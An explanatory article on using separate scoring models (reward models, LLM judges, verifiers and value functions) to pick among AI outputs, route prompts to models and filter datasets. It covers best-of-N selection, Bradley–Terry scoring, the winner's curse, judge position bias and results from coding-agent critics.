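# Using a Separate Scoring Model to Choose Among AI Outputs, Models and Datasets

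## What is a scoring model, and what can it choose between?

A generative model, or generator, such as a language model or an image model, can give many different answers to the same request because its output is partly random, and some answers are better than others. A scoring model is a separate model that estimates how good each answer is, so that a developer or a product can keep the best. The options being scored are called candidates. They can be answers, but developers also use scoring models to decide which of several generators should handle a request and which examples should go into a training set.

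Search engines ranked results by learned scores long before language models could write. The practice took its present form in two OpenAI projects. In one of them, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 human comparisons of pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a scoring model to predict which summary people would prefer, and then trained a generator to produce summaries that scored highly. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

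A year later, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) applied a similar idea to school arithmetic and used the scores to choose an output. A generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem, a scoring model estimated the probability that each was correct, and the system returned the solution with the highest estimate. With 6 billion parameters in each model, the system slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter generator that wrote only one solution per problem. OpenAI compared the gain to that from making the generator thirty times larger.

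### Why judging can be easier than producing

Both projects relied on the fact that recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three forms of this asymmetry in *The Future of Facts*. In computation, checking a proposed solution to a hard puzzle can take far fewer steps than finding one. With facts, the difference is like that between picking a name from a list and recalling it. In matters of taste, people can recognise good prose that they couldn't have written, although nobody can measure its quality as cleanly as they can check a sum.

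Their figures for OpenAI's GPT 5.4 illustrate the size of the factual gap. The model gave the correct final score of a basketball game from around 2013 half the time. It accepted the true score 80% of the time when shown it, and rejected a false score 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a game's score and one of them is right. If the two checks are independent, the model accepts only the true score in 0.80 × 0.88, or 70%, of cases, and only the false one in 2.4%. In the remaining 27% or so, it accepts both or neither, so it can't settle the dispute.

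A model can become good at judging answers without becoming good at producing them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a version of this for language models that score a response by how much training has raised its probability. Such a model can rate correct responses above incorrect ones while its chance of writing a correct response grows by no more than a constant factor, so a chance that began near zero can stay near zero.

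The asymmetry can also shrink or reverse. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) ties it to the number of correct answers. When there is only one, anyone who can produce it can also check a candidate by comparing the two, but someone who can only check may have to try many candidates to find it. As the number of correct answers grows, producing one gets easier because any of them will do, but a checker must still separate the correct from the nearly correct. For example, it may be harder to decide whether a stranger's tangled program sorts every list than to write a short program that does.

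A model can also accept an outdated answer when checking, even after it has learned to produce the new one. Davidson and colleagues taught models a fact and then retrained them on a changed version. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the old and the new one.

The evidence from hard mathematics is mixed. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematical experts graded 1,860 steps in 200 competition solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model then graded its own solutions, and on all but a few problems the share of steps it graded correctly was larger than the share it had written correctly. Weaker models failed by passing almost everything. The published figures for Llama 3.3 70B imply that it approved about 98% of the sound steps and caught only about 10% of the faulty ones. A scoring model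 like that can hardly choose between candidates, because it gives nearly all of them the same mark.

Models that were better at solving such problems also tended to be better at checking solutions, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require some solving ability. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier found that a large generator paired with a small scoring model beat a small generator paired with a large one, which seems to conflict with this. But their scoring models had trained on the generator's own attempts at easy problems, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that these models relied heavily on coarse heuristics. Such heuristics probably don't work on olympiad proofs.

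### Turning comparisons into scores

A sum has a right answer and a summary does not. For summaries, essays or pictures, developers usually show people two candidates and record which one they prefer. They then need to turn thousands of such choices into a number for each candidate, and the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the form now in use. Each response to a prompt has a score $r$, and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

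$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose summary A scores 2.1 and summary B scores 0.9. The difference is 1.2, $e^{-1.2}$ is about 0.30, and $1/(1 + 0.30)$ is about 0.77, so the formula predicts that A would win about 77 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

To get the scores in the first place, developers take a language model, add a small layer that returns one number at the end of the text, and adjust the whole to minimise a loss, meaning a penalty for bad predictions:

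$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26, and training pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the person chose B, the loss is about 1.46, and training pulls them towards each other more than three times as hard.

Both formulas use only the difference between the scores. Scores of 102.1 and 100.9 would give the same 77%, so the scores have no natural zero, which is a problem when averaging them across prompts. Stiennon and colleagues set one by shifting all scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

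The formula also assumes that each response has one underlying strength, so it cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), and it produces a compromise when two groups of people want opposite things. It doesn't account for how strongly someone preferred the winning response. Lambert reports that Meta added a margin to the loss for Llama 2 to capture this, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

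### Kinds of scoring model

A scoring model trained this way is called a reward model. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Several other kinds of scoring model are in use, and they differ in what they need and in how early they can produce a score.

| Kind | Takes in | Returns | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Prompt and one finished response | A single number | After the response is complete |
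| Judge | Instructions, prompt, and one or more finished responses | A grade or a preferred response, usually with reasons | After the response is complete |
| Verifier | Problem and proposed solution, sometimes with tests or a reference answer | A probability of being correct, or pass/fail | Usually after the solution is complete |
| Step-by-step scorer | Problem and the solution so far | A score for each step | While the solution is under way |
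| Value function | Prompt or partial output, for a given generator | The result to expect from that generator | Before or during generation |

A judge is a language model that gives its assessment in words. It may need only a prompt and no further training. One widely copied prompt, reproduced by Lambert, instructs the model to compare two answers, explain briefly and give a verdict of A, B or tie, without favouring an answer for its position or length. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, conclude from their survey of reasoning tasks that models that write a critique generally perform better than those that return only a number, but use more computation. Lambert, writing about preference training more broadly, finds that models that write critiques tend to score below ordinary reward models on the standard tests. The better choice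 probably depends on the task, and on whether step-by-step reasoning helps to judge it.

Verifiers learn from solutions individually labeled correct or incorrect, rather than from comparisons between solutions. Some tasks don't require a learned verifier, because a program can run code against tests or match an answer to a known result.

### Scoring a text and forecasting a generator

A reward model scores a finished text, and the score doesn't depend on which generator wrote it. A value function estimates how well a particular generator will do from a given prompt or half-written answer, so the right estimate for the same text changes with the generator. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses the standard definition, in which the value of a situation under a policy (a fixed way of acting) is the return expected if the agent keeps following that policy.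 In its experiments with games, an agent sampled four possible actions, a second model predicted what each would lead to, and a value function picked the action with the best prospects.

The 2020 summarisation project used a reward model that scored only whole summaries, along with a value function that scored partial ones. The value function started with a copy of the reward model's parameters and was then trained to predict, partway through a summary, the reward the generator would eventually receive.

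People sometimes confuse the two ideas when discussing step-by-step scorers. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that the literature sometimes uses "reward model" and "value model" interchangeably, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) has to specify which sense it intends. Much of the confusion comes from how developers label the training data. Paying people to check every step is expensive, so many developers have a model complete the solution several times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. As *SCAN* (2025) points out, a scorer trained on these labels estimates how likely that model is to succeed from the step, rather than whether the step is correct. These can differ because a strong model may still reach the right answer after a wrong step, while a weak model may fail after a correct one.

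Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained one scorer on 860,000 samples labelled by completion and another on 264,000 samples with human labels. On a test of finding the first wrong step, the human-labelled scorer averaged 56.5 out of 100 and the completion-labelled scorer 40.1. When choosing among eight complete solutions, the completion-labelled scorer was right 65.9% of the time and the human-labelled scorer 64.9%. This gap is small, but its direction makes sense because a choice counted as right if its final answer was right, and the completion labels were also based on final answers.

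### Choosing a model or a dataset

The 2021 arithmetic system chose among outputs, but a scoring model can also choose which generator should answer a prompt. Ideally, a developer makes that choice before paying any generator to answer, when there is no output yet for a reward model to score. *$V_0$* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a value function that takes the new prompt and a record of which earlier prompts a generator got right and wrong, and returns the probability that the generator will succeed. A router can then compare these probabilities with each model's price and send the prompt to the most suitable one. The value function scored between 0.88 and 0.89 at predicting which prompts a generator would solve, for three generators early in their training, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An ordinary reward model scored between 0.54 and 0.66 on the same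 task.

With datasets, a scoring model is most often used as a filter. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 method in which Dong and colleagues had a language model generate responses, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the language model further on the highest-scoring ones. This builds a dataset one example at a time. Choosing between two finished datasets is harder, because the choice depends on how good a model each would produce, and a set of individually excellent examples may be repetitive or leave something out.

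### Score and true value

In all of these cases, the score stands in for the candidate's true value, which is whatever the choice is meant to maximise, such as how useful a summary is to its reader or whether a proof holds. A scoring model would be unnecessary if anyone could easily measure the true value of every candidate. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* calls the reward model "only a proxy for human preferences" and notes that it was trained on a small amount of comparison data from a narrow range of summaries.

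Labels can miss part of the target before any model is trained on them. In a project that preceded the summarisation work, the people comparing outputs gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought mediocre, and the generator learned to write summaries like those. For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely, and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so even the people who had defined a good summary did not share a single standard. The arithmetic verifiers had a cleaner label, but it still missed part of the target because a solution counted as correct whenever its final answer was right, even if its reasoning was flawed.

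A score is useful if it ranks the candidates in the right order, even if it doesn't equal their true value. The order matters mostly near the top, since a mistake about which of two bad answers is worse doesn't affect the final choice. A bad candidate with a high score does more harm because it may be chosen. Searching through more candidates makes finding one of these more likely, so it can eventually make the result worse.

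## How does choosing the best of several outputs work, and how much does it gain?

The 2021 arithmetic system chose among its 100 solutions by best-of-N sampling, the simplest way to use a scoring model. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, describe the standard procedure, which has three steps:

1. The generator answers the same prompt N times, independently and with its usual randomness.
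2. The scoring model scores each of the N responses.
3. The system returns the highest-scoring response and discards the others.

Choosing the best of N outputs doesn't change the generator, so a developer can add this method to an existing product without retraining the generator. Each request requires N generations and N scorings. Because no response depends on another, a server with spare capacity can generate them all at once, and the user waits only for the slowest.

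### How large a gain to expect

Suppose the true values of a generator's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A response picked at random is worth $\mu$ on average. A perfect scoring model would always pick the most valuable of N responses, whose expected value is $\mu + m_N\sigma$. Here $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16.

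Real scores only partly track true value. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two among responses to this prompt. If score and true value are jointly normal, a response whose score lies $z$ standard deviations above the average score has an expected true value of $\mu + \rho\sigma z$. The winner's score lies $m_N$ standard deviations above average, so the expected gain over a random pick is

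$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma\,m_N$$

With 16 candidates and a correlation of 0.6, the gain is 0.6 × 1.77, or about 1.06 standard deviations. If the marks for the generator's essays have a standard deviation of 5 out of 100, choosing the best of 16 adds a little over 5 marks.

The multiplier grows slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for large N. Doubling the candidates from 16 to 32 raises the gain from 1.06 to 1.24. Improving the correlation from 0.6 to 0.7 at N = 16 gives the same gain without generating more candidates. A perfect scoring model with four candidates would roughly match the imperfect one with 16. The gain also depends on $\sigma$, so selection helps little when the generator writes nearly the same answer every time. If the correlation is negative, selection does worse than a random pick.

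The formula assumes that the same correlation holds among the highest scores, where the chosen output comes from. When it doesn't, adding more candidates can eventually lower the chosen output's true value.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

In the same example, the winner's score overstates its true value. If each score is the true value plus independent noise, and the unit is the standard deviation of true value, a correlation of 0.6 requires the noise to have a variance of 1/0.36 − 1, or 1.78, which gives the scores a standard deviation of 1.67. The winner's score is then 1.77 × 1.67, or 2.94, above average, but its true value is only 1.06 above average. The true advantage is 36% of the apparent one, which is the square of the correlation, and the other 64% is noise. This overstatement, called the winner's curse, occurs because candidates whose noise raises their scores are more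 likely to win.

| Candidates | Gain with a perfect scoring model | Gain with correlation 0.6 | Apparent gain from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 1.72 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.85 | 2.37 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 2.94 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.24 | 3.45 |

The top-scoring candidate is still the best choice despite the winner's curse, because correcting for the curse shrinks every score towards the average by the same factor and leaves the order unchanged. But a developer who reported the average winning score as the improvement would overstate it almost threefold, and the overstatement grows with N. To measure the actual improvement, the developer has to assess the winners again by a method whose errors are independent of the first scores.

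### How far selection moves the outputs

Best-of-N returns outputs from a different distribution than the generator's own, since high-scoring outputs become more common. Researchers measure the shift with the KL divergence. For each output, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, then average over the outputs that selection returns. The usual formula is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

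We can derive the formula by describing each output by the share $u$ of the generator's outputs that score below it. For a single draw, $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ draws, the density at $u$ is $Nu^{N-1}$, so selection makes an output there $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely. The logarithm of that ratio is $\log N + (N-1)\log u$. Among selected outputs, $\log u$ averages $-1/N$, so the logarithm of the ratio averages $\log N - (N-1)/N$. With natural logarithms, 16 candidates give 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84.

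Several influential papers, including the 2020 summarisation work, treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when N draws hardly ever include a duplicate, as with long essays, but very loose when the generator can only answer yes or no. If those two answers are equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula keeps rising with N. Researchers plot quality against KL divergence to compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning, so using the formula on short answers makes best-of-N appear to change the generator's outputs more than it does.

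Beirami and colleagues also showed that the highest-scoring of N candidates outscores one fresh draw from the generator at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 94% for 16 candidates. In the normal example, where score and true value have a correlation of 0.6, the winner has a higher true value than the fresh draw only about 79% of the time.

### Scoring candidates singly or against each other

A judge can also choose by comparing candidates directly. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pointwise judging, which scores each response separately, from pairwise judging, which picks the better of two, and listwise judging, which picks the best from a longer list.

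Comparing responses directly helps most when separate scores are too coarse to tell them apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored responses one at a time gave both members of a pair the same score 59.8% of the time, which left the choice to chance. When asked which response was better, it tied only 3.9% of the time. Its share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, where 0% is a coin toss and 100% is a perfect choice. The test used only two candidates at a time, so it doesn't show how well comparison works with more.

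Finer scores can also break the ties. A judge that writes "5" may have put 60% of its probability on 5 and 40% on 4. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the written score with the probability-weighted average, which here is 4.6. They tested this on two attempts to speed up a database query, only one of them correct. Over 100 repetitions on a five-point scale, the written scores tied 88 times and were higher for the correct attempt 12 times. Breaking the ties with a coin flip would give about 56 correct choices. The averaged scores picked the correct attempt 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on a 20-point scale.

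A judge can pick a winner without a good basis for the choice. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges gave both responses in a pair nearly equal scores on average, with mean gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. The same judges still picked winners when asked to compare the responses, and their verdicts often flipped when the question was repeated.

Comparisons also depend on which response comes first. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measured an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points for the response in first position, and up to 25 points for some systems. That average is larger than the median improvement claimed in 53 published comparisons of this type, which was 7.0 points. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) keeps a preference only if both orders agree, and otherwise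 picks at random. Running both orders doubles the number of comparisons and may not be enough. *PsychePass* (2026), which compares language models as therapists, reports that swapping the order did not remove the bias in pilot tests. It instead cut the two conversations into stages and alternated which one came first.

Order also affects single scores, though less. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores can shift the result, and that averaging over about three random orders captured most of the available improvement.

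The number of judgements depends on the format. Scoring 16 candidates singly takes 16 judgements, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders. A knockout tournament needs only N − 1 matches, which means 15 judgements, or 30 in both orders. This saving would have no drawback if preferences were consistent, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that they can be circular. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The draw then decides a knockout among the three, because whichever candidate sits out the first round wins.

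Kwok and colleagues compromise by arranging the candidates in a random ring and comparing neighbours, so that each candidate appears once in first position and once in second. They then compare the few leading candidates with all the others. With 16 candidates and three leaders, this takes 58 comparisons.

Guan and Du got good results from a knockout tournament, despite its risks. They had several judges compare each pair, each on a single aspect such as logical soundness, and let the majority decide. With eight candidates per problem, across three generators and five kinds of task in mathematics, general knowledge and chess, their method gave the best result in 14 of 15 cases. It beat a leading reward model, the most common answer, and a system in which judges of the same aspects approved or rejected each candidate separately. The comparison with separate approvals wasn't quite even, because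 with five aspects and each pair judged in both orders, a tournament of eight takes 70 judgements, while separate approvals take 40.

A scoring model can also learn from comparisons and then score candidates singly, as ordinary reward models do. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, did this for image generation and editing, but found that Bradley–Terry training kept pushing the scores of two compared outputs apart even after their order was right. Their version stops rewarding a wider gap once it passes a set margin. Scoring candidates singly takes only one judgement per candidate and avoids any effect of presentation order, so it is probably the sensible default for large N, with direct comparison reserved for the top few.

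### Tasks with a right answer

The normal distribution doesn't fit tasks where each candidate is either right or wrong. For these tasks, the success rate is the chance that at least one candidate is correct, called coverage, multiplied by the chance that the system picks a correct one when there is one. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others. Five attempts include a correct one with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the scoring model picks a correct one in 70% of those cases, the system succeeds on 58% of such problems, compared with 30% for a random pick.

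Coverage usually rises more slowly than this on a real set of problems, because the generator solves some on the first attempt and can't solve others at all. More attempts help only with the rest.

When answers are short enough to check for matches, a system can pick the most common one without using a scoring model. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, compared this majority vote with several scoring models on mathematics problems, using up to 128 candidates. Voting often stopped improving when the correct answer wasn't the most common one. Their own scoring model had its clearest advantage with large sets of candidates, because it could pick a correct answer that few candidates gave.

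### Selection in coding agents

Some of the best evidence on selection comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands to complete programming tasks. These agents are often tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An edit counts as correct if it passes the project's tests, which neither the agent nor the scoring model can see.

In *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, Wang (2025) reported that OpenHands, an open-source agent, solved 60.6% of SWE-Bench Verified issues with one attempt and 66.4% when a trained scoring model, or critic, chose among five attempts. To train the critic, the OpenHands team collected attempts at other tasks and ran the unit tests on each finished solution. The last action in an attempt received a value of 1 if the tests passed and 0 if they failed. Each earlier action received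 0.99 times the value of the one after it, so an action 50 steps before the end of a successful attempt had a value of about 0.61. The critic learned to predict these values.

In *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a system from Stanford and Oxford, the generator produced ten edits for each issue, each with its own test script. The system ran every script on every edit and kept the three edits that passed the most. A language model then wrote more tests to distinguish those three and chose one. The system solved 57.4% of the issues, while a random pick would have solved 45.8%. At least one of the ten edits was correct for 69.8% of the issues, so selection achieved about half of the possible gain. Selection accounted for 5.8% of the total cost of about $2,300. Asking a model to choose directly among all ten edits did worse than counting passed tests.

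Results from 2026 cover both weaker and stronger generators. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore each project and write a checklist for a good fix, which a judge then applied to 16 candidate edits. For edits by the model Qwen3-Coder, this raised the success rate from 39.6% for a random pick to 54.2%, compared with 50.2% for a judge that assessed each edit without a checklist and 49.0% for tests written by an agent. Kwok and colleagues reported that on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 83.1% of the time with one attempt and 86.5% with a choice among five.

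Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a newer OpenHands critic on records of real use. They tested it on the 148 SWE-bench Verified issues where only some of eight attempts had succeeded. It chose a correct attempt for 73.8% of them, compared with 57.9% for a random pick. On the other 352 issues, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, so selection makes no difference, and the gain of 15.9 points amounts to about 4.7 points on the full benchmark.

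| Study and task | Candidates | Random pick | Selected | Some candidate correct | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% | 48% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| Wang and colleagues, 148 mixed issues | 8 | 57.9% | 73.8% | 100% | 38% |
| Kwok and colleagues, Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
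| Kwok and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified, three generators | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The last column allows a fairer comparison than the success rates, although the tasks and numbers of candidates still differ. Even good selection methods achieved only about half of the possible gain or less. The three-generator result is weaker than it looks, because the best of the three generators solved 76.8% by itself.

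The gain depends heavily on the scoring model. In *SWE-World* (2026), a scoring model that predicted a test report for each edit raised the success rate from 55.0% with one attempt to 68.2% with eight. On the same candidates, a 32-billion-parameter OpenHands verifier reached only 59.6%, and its results fluctuated with more than about three candidates. A critic that Wang and colleagues trained only on benchmark tasks chose correctly for 45.6% of the mixed issues, 12 points below a random pick.

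A model that hasn't been trained to judge code can be at least as lenient as the weaker graders of competition mathematics. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) found that a 30-billion-parameter model flagged only 51 of 14,704 failed coding attempts. After they trained it on attempts labelled by unit tests, it caught 64% of the failures and approved 85% of the successes. Its overall accuracy was 78%, a moderate improvement on the 66% it would have scored by approving every attempt.

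### When to stop drawing candidates

A fixed N wastes effort on prompts where the first few responses are already good. An adaptive system looks at the scores so far and draws again only if the expected improvement is worth the cost. Jacobson and colleagues give a formula for that improvement. Let $u$ be the share of the generator's responses that the best one so far would outscore. With $n$ more draws, the expected increase in that share is

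$$\frac{n}{n+1}-u+\frac{u^{\,n+1}}{n+1}$$

Eight more draws should raise the best response's percentile rank by about 39 points if it currently outscores half of all responses ($u$ = 0.5), but by only about 3 points if it already outscores 90% of them.

The system has to estimate $u$ from the first batch. Jacobson and colleagues found that their initial estimate was too high on average, which would make the system stop too early, so they corrected it with a model fitted to scores from other prompts. The formula also uses improvements in score, and only part of an increase in score reflects an increase in true value, so a less accurate scoring model is a reason to stop sooner.

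Generating several responses takes the user's time as well as computation. Drawing one response at a time wastes the fewest responses but makes the user wait for each in turn, so Jacobson and colleagues allow at most two batches. Their system times the first batch to predict how long the second would take. If the server is slow, the system accepts a response that it would have tried to beat with a second batch on a fast server.

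Simulations with 24 combinations of generator, reward model and prompt set measured how much computation and waiting the method saved while matching the scores from a fixed 40 candidates. When waiting was not counted, the method saved 10.1%, and it would have saved 25.0% if the system had known the true distribution of scores. When each second of waiting counted as much as 100 responses and larger batches took proportionally longer, it saved 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for a version that ignored the measured delay. But when large batches took no longer than small ones, it saved almost nothing, because the system could draw more candidates at the start. The benefit on a real server therefore depends on how busy the server is, and nobody has yet tested the method on one.

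Stopping early is more attractive for coding agents, whose attempts can take hundreds of steps. Wang and colleagues tried accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5, up to a limit of eight. On the 148 mixed issues, this rule beat a random pick by 17.7 points and used 1.35 attempts on average. The gain was slightly larger than from scoring all eight, but by fewer than three issues. However, the critic that did worse than random at choosing among eight also gained 12.9 points under this rule, so the gain may partly reflect how the test worked.

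A system can also save tokens (the units of text that a model processes) within a single attempt by predicting the result before the agent finishes. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tested this with two generators on SWE-bench Verified. The method matched the best competing scoring model that didn't run code, while using 15.3% as many tokens with one generator and 74.2% as many with the other.

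## Can average scores rank whole models?

A developer choosing one generator for a product has to decide before seeing the requests it will handle, so they can't use best-of-N. Developers usually give every generator the same prompts, score all the answers, and reduce each generator's scores to a single number.

### Mean score and win rate

That figure can be the mean score, which averages a generator's scores over all the prompts, or the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which its answer outscores a rival's. The two can rank generators in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

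| Prompt | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | A |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | A |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | A |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.9 | A |
| 5 | −3.0 | 1.8 | B |
| Result | mean 0.90 | mean 1.60 | A wins 80% |

Model A can beat model B on four prompts out of five and still have the lower mean score because its answer to the fifth was terrible. A win rate ignores the size of each win. The mean is probably the better guide when an occasional terrible answer does a lot of harm. However, a single anomalous score can also decide the mean, so it's worth reading the answers that received extreme scores.

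Applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each pair of scores is a compromise. It gives A a 60% chance of being preferred on the first prompt, 57% on each of the next three, and under 1% on the last. These chances average 47%, so if the scores are accurate, A would narrowly lose a vote among people. Counting wins gave A 80% because it treated A's slight advantage on each of the first four prompts as a certain win.

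With more than two generators, a win rate has to specify the opponents. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, use the probability that people prefer a generator's output to that of a rival picked at random from the rest. Measuring this requires comparing every pair, and 12 generators make 66 pairs. If some pairs are compared more often than others, the raw win rate is too high for generators that mostly faced weak rivals.

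Many public rankings therefore apply the Bradley–Terry model to whole generators. Each generator gets one strength score, and the scores are fitted together to best predict all the recorded results, so beating a strong rival counts for more. The Elo system used in chess is similar but updates its ratings after each match. Chatzi and colleagues note that this makes the ratings depend on the order in which comparisons arrive, a problem that Bradley–Terry avoids.

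*DSArena* (2026) ranked language models as data science agents this way, using 2,038 human votes. Claude Opus 5 came first by 133 rating points, with a 95% confidence interval from 73 to 196. A 133-point lead corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons with the runner-up, and the ends of the interval correspond to about 60% and 76%. Claude Opus 5 is therefore clearly ahead, but by an uncertain margin.

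Rankings from small prompt sets are much less certain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared eight ways of instructing one small model to sort support tickets. With 20 tickets drawn at random from 120, the version with the highest average score was not the best one 43% of the time. The tickets had known correct answers, so these errors came only from the small sample.

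Average scores from different judges aren't directly comparable. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. A developer who upgrades the judge should therefore rescore the older generators before comparing them with new ones.

### The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores

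Reward models trained on comparisons have a further problem. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $c(x)$ be any number that depends only on the prompt. Define a second scoring model by $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y_A)-r'(x,y_B)=r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)$$

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only this difference, so both scoring models have the same loss on every comparison, and more comparisons can't determine which constants are right. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) state this formally in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, writing that a generator's expected score on a prompt is "not identified" under the Bradley–Terry model.

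When two generators answer the same prompts, each constant enters both means equally and cancels. When A answers one set of prompts, $P_A$, and B answers another, $P_B$, the difference between their means becomes

$$\text{A's new lead}=\text{A's old lead}+\overline{c}(P_A)-\overline{c}(P_B)$$

where $\overline{c}$ is the average constant over a set. The table shows three scoring models that fit the same comparisons equally well:

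| Constants added to prompts 1 and 2 | Prompt 1: A, B | Prompt 2: A, B | A's lead if both answer both prompts | A's lead if A answers only prompt 1 and B only prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0, 0.5 | 2.0, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| +3 and −4 | 4.0, 3.5 | −2.0, −3.0 | 0.75 | 7.0 |
| −3 and +4 | −2.0, −2.5 | 6.0, 5.0 | 0.75 | −7.0 |

A leads by 0.75 points under all three when both generators answer the same prompts, but if their prompts differ, they can tie or either can lead by 7 points.

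This matters when a company compares average scores from live use, where each generator receives different requests, or compares this month's average with last month's. Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt removes that prompt's constant, whereas shifting all the scores by one amount, as Stiennon and colleagues did, does not. The comparison can still be unfair if one generator received harder prompts. This is also true of comparisons that use a verifier, even though its probability of correctness means the same thing for every problem.

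In practice, the constants are fairly predictable. Hasanaliyev and colleagues found that a simple formula could predict much of the variation in a generator's average score from the prompt alone. They suggest that training data with many prompts and few responses to each may push a reward model towards a common scale, and that refusals may score low whatever the prompt. But average scores can still be misleading when the constants are predictable. If a reward model scored every poem two points above every program, the averages would be easy to predict, but a generator that mostly wrote poems would still look better than one that mostly wrote code.

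### Early rankings of image generators

Researchers in image generation began ranking whole generators by learned preference scores in 2023. The standard measures until then included the Inception Score, which is higher when images are recognisable and varied, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) collected 25,205 choices that users of a Discord server had made between images for the same prompt. The Inception Score barely differed between the images users chose, which averaged 16.27, and those they rejected, which averaged 16.23.

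The team then trained a scoring model on the choices, starting from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. On 398 pairs, each with one image from DALL·E and one from Stable Diffusion, the scoring model's choices matched people's 61.5% of the time, compared with 56.8% for the original CLIP. People agreed with one another 63.5% of the time.

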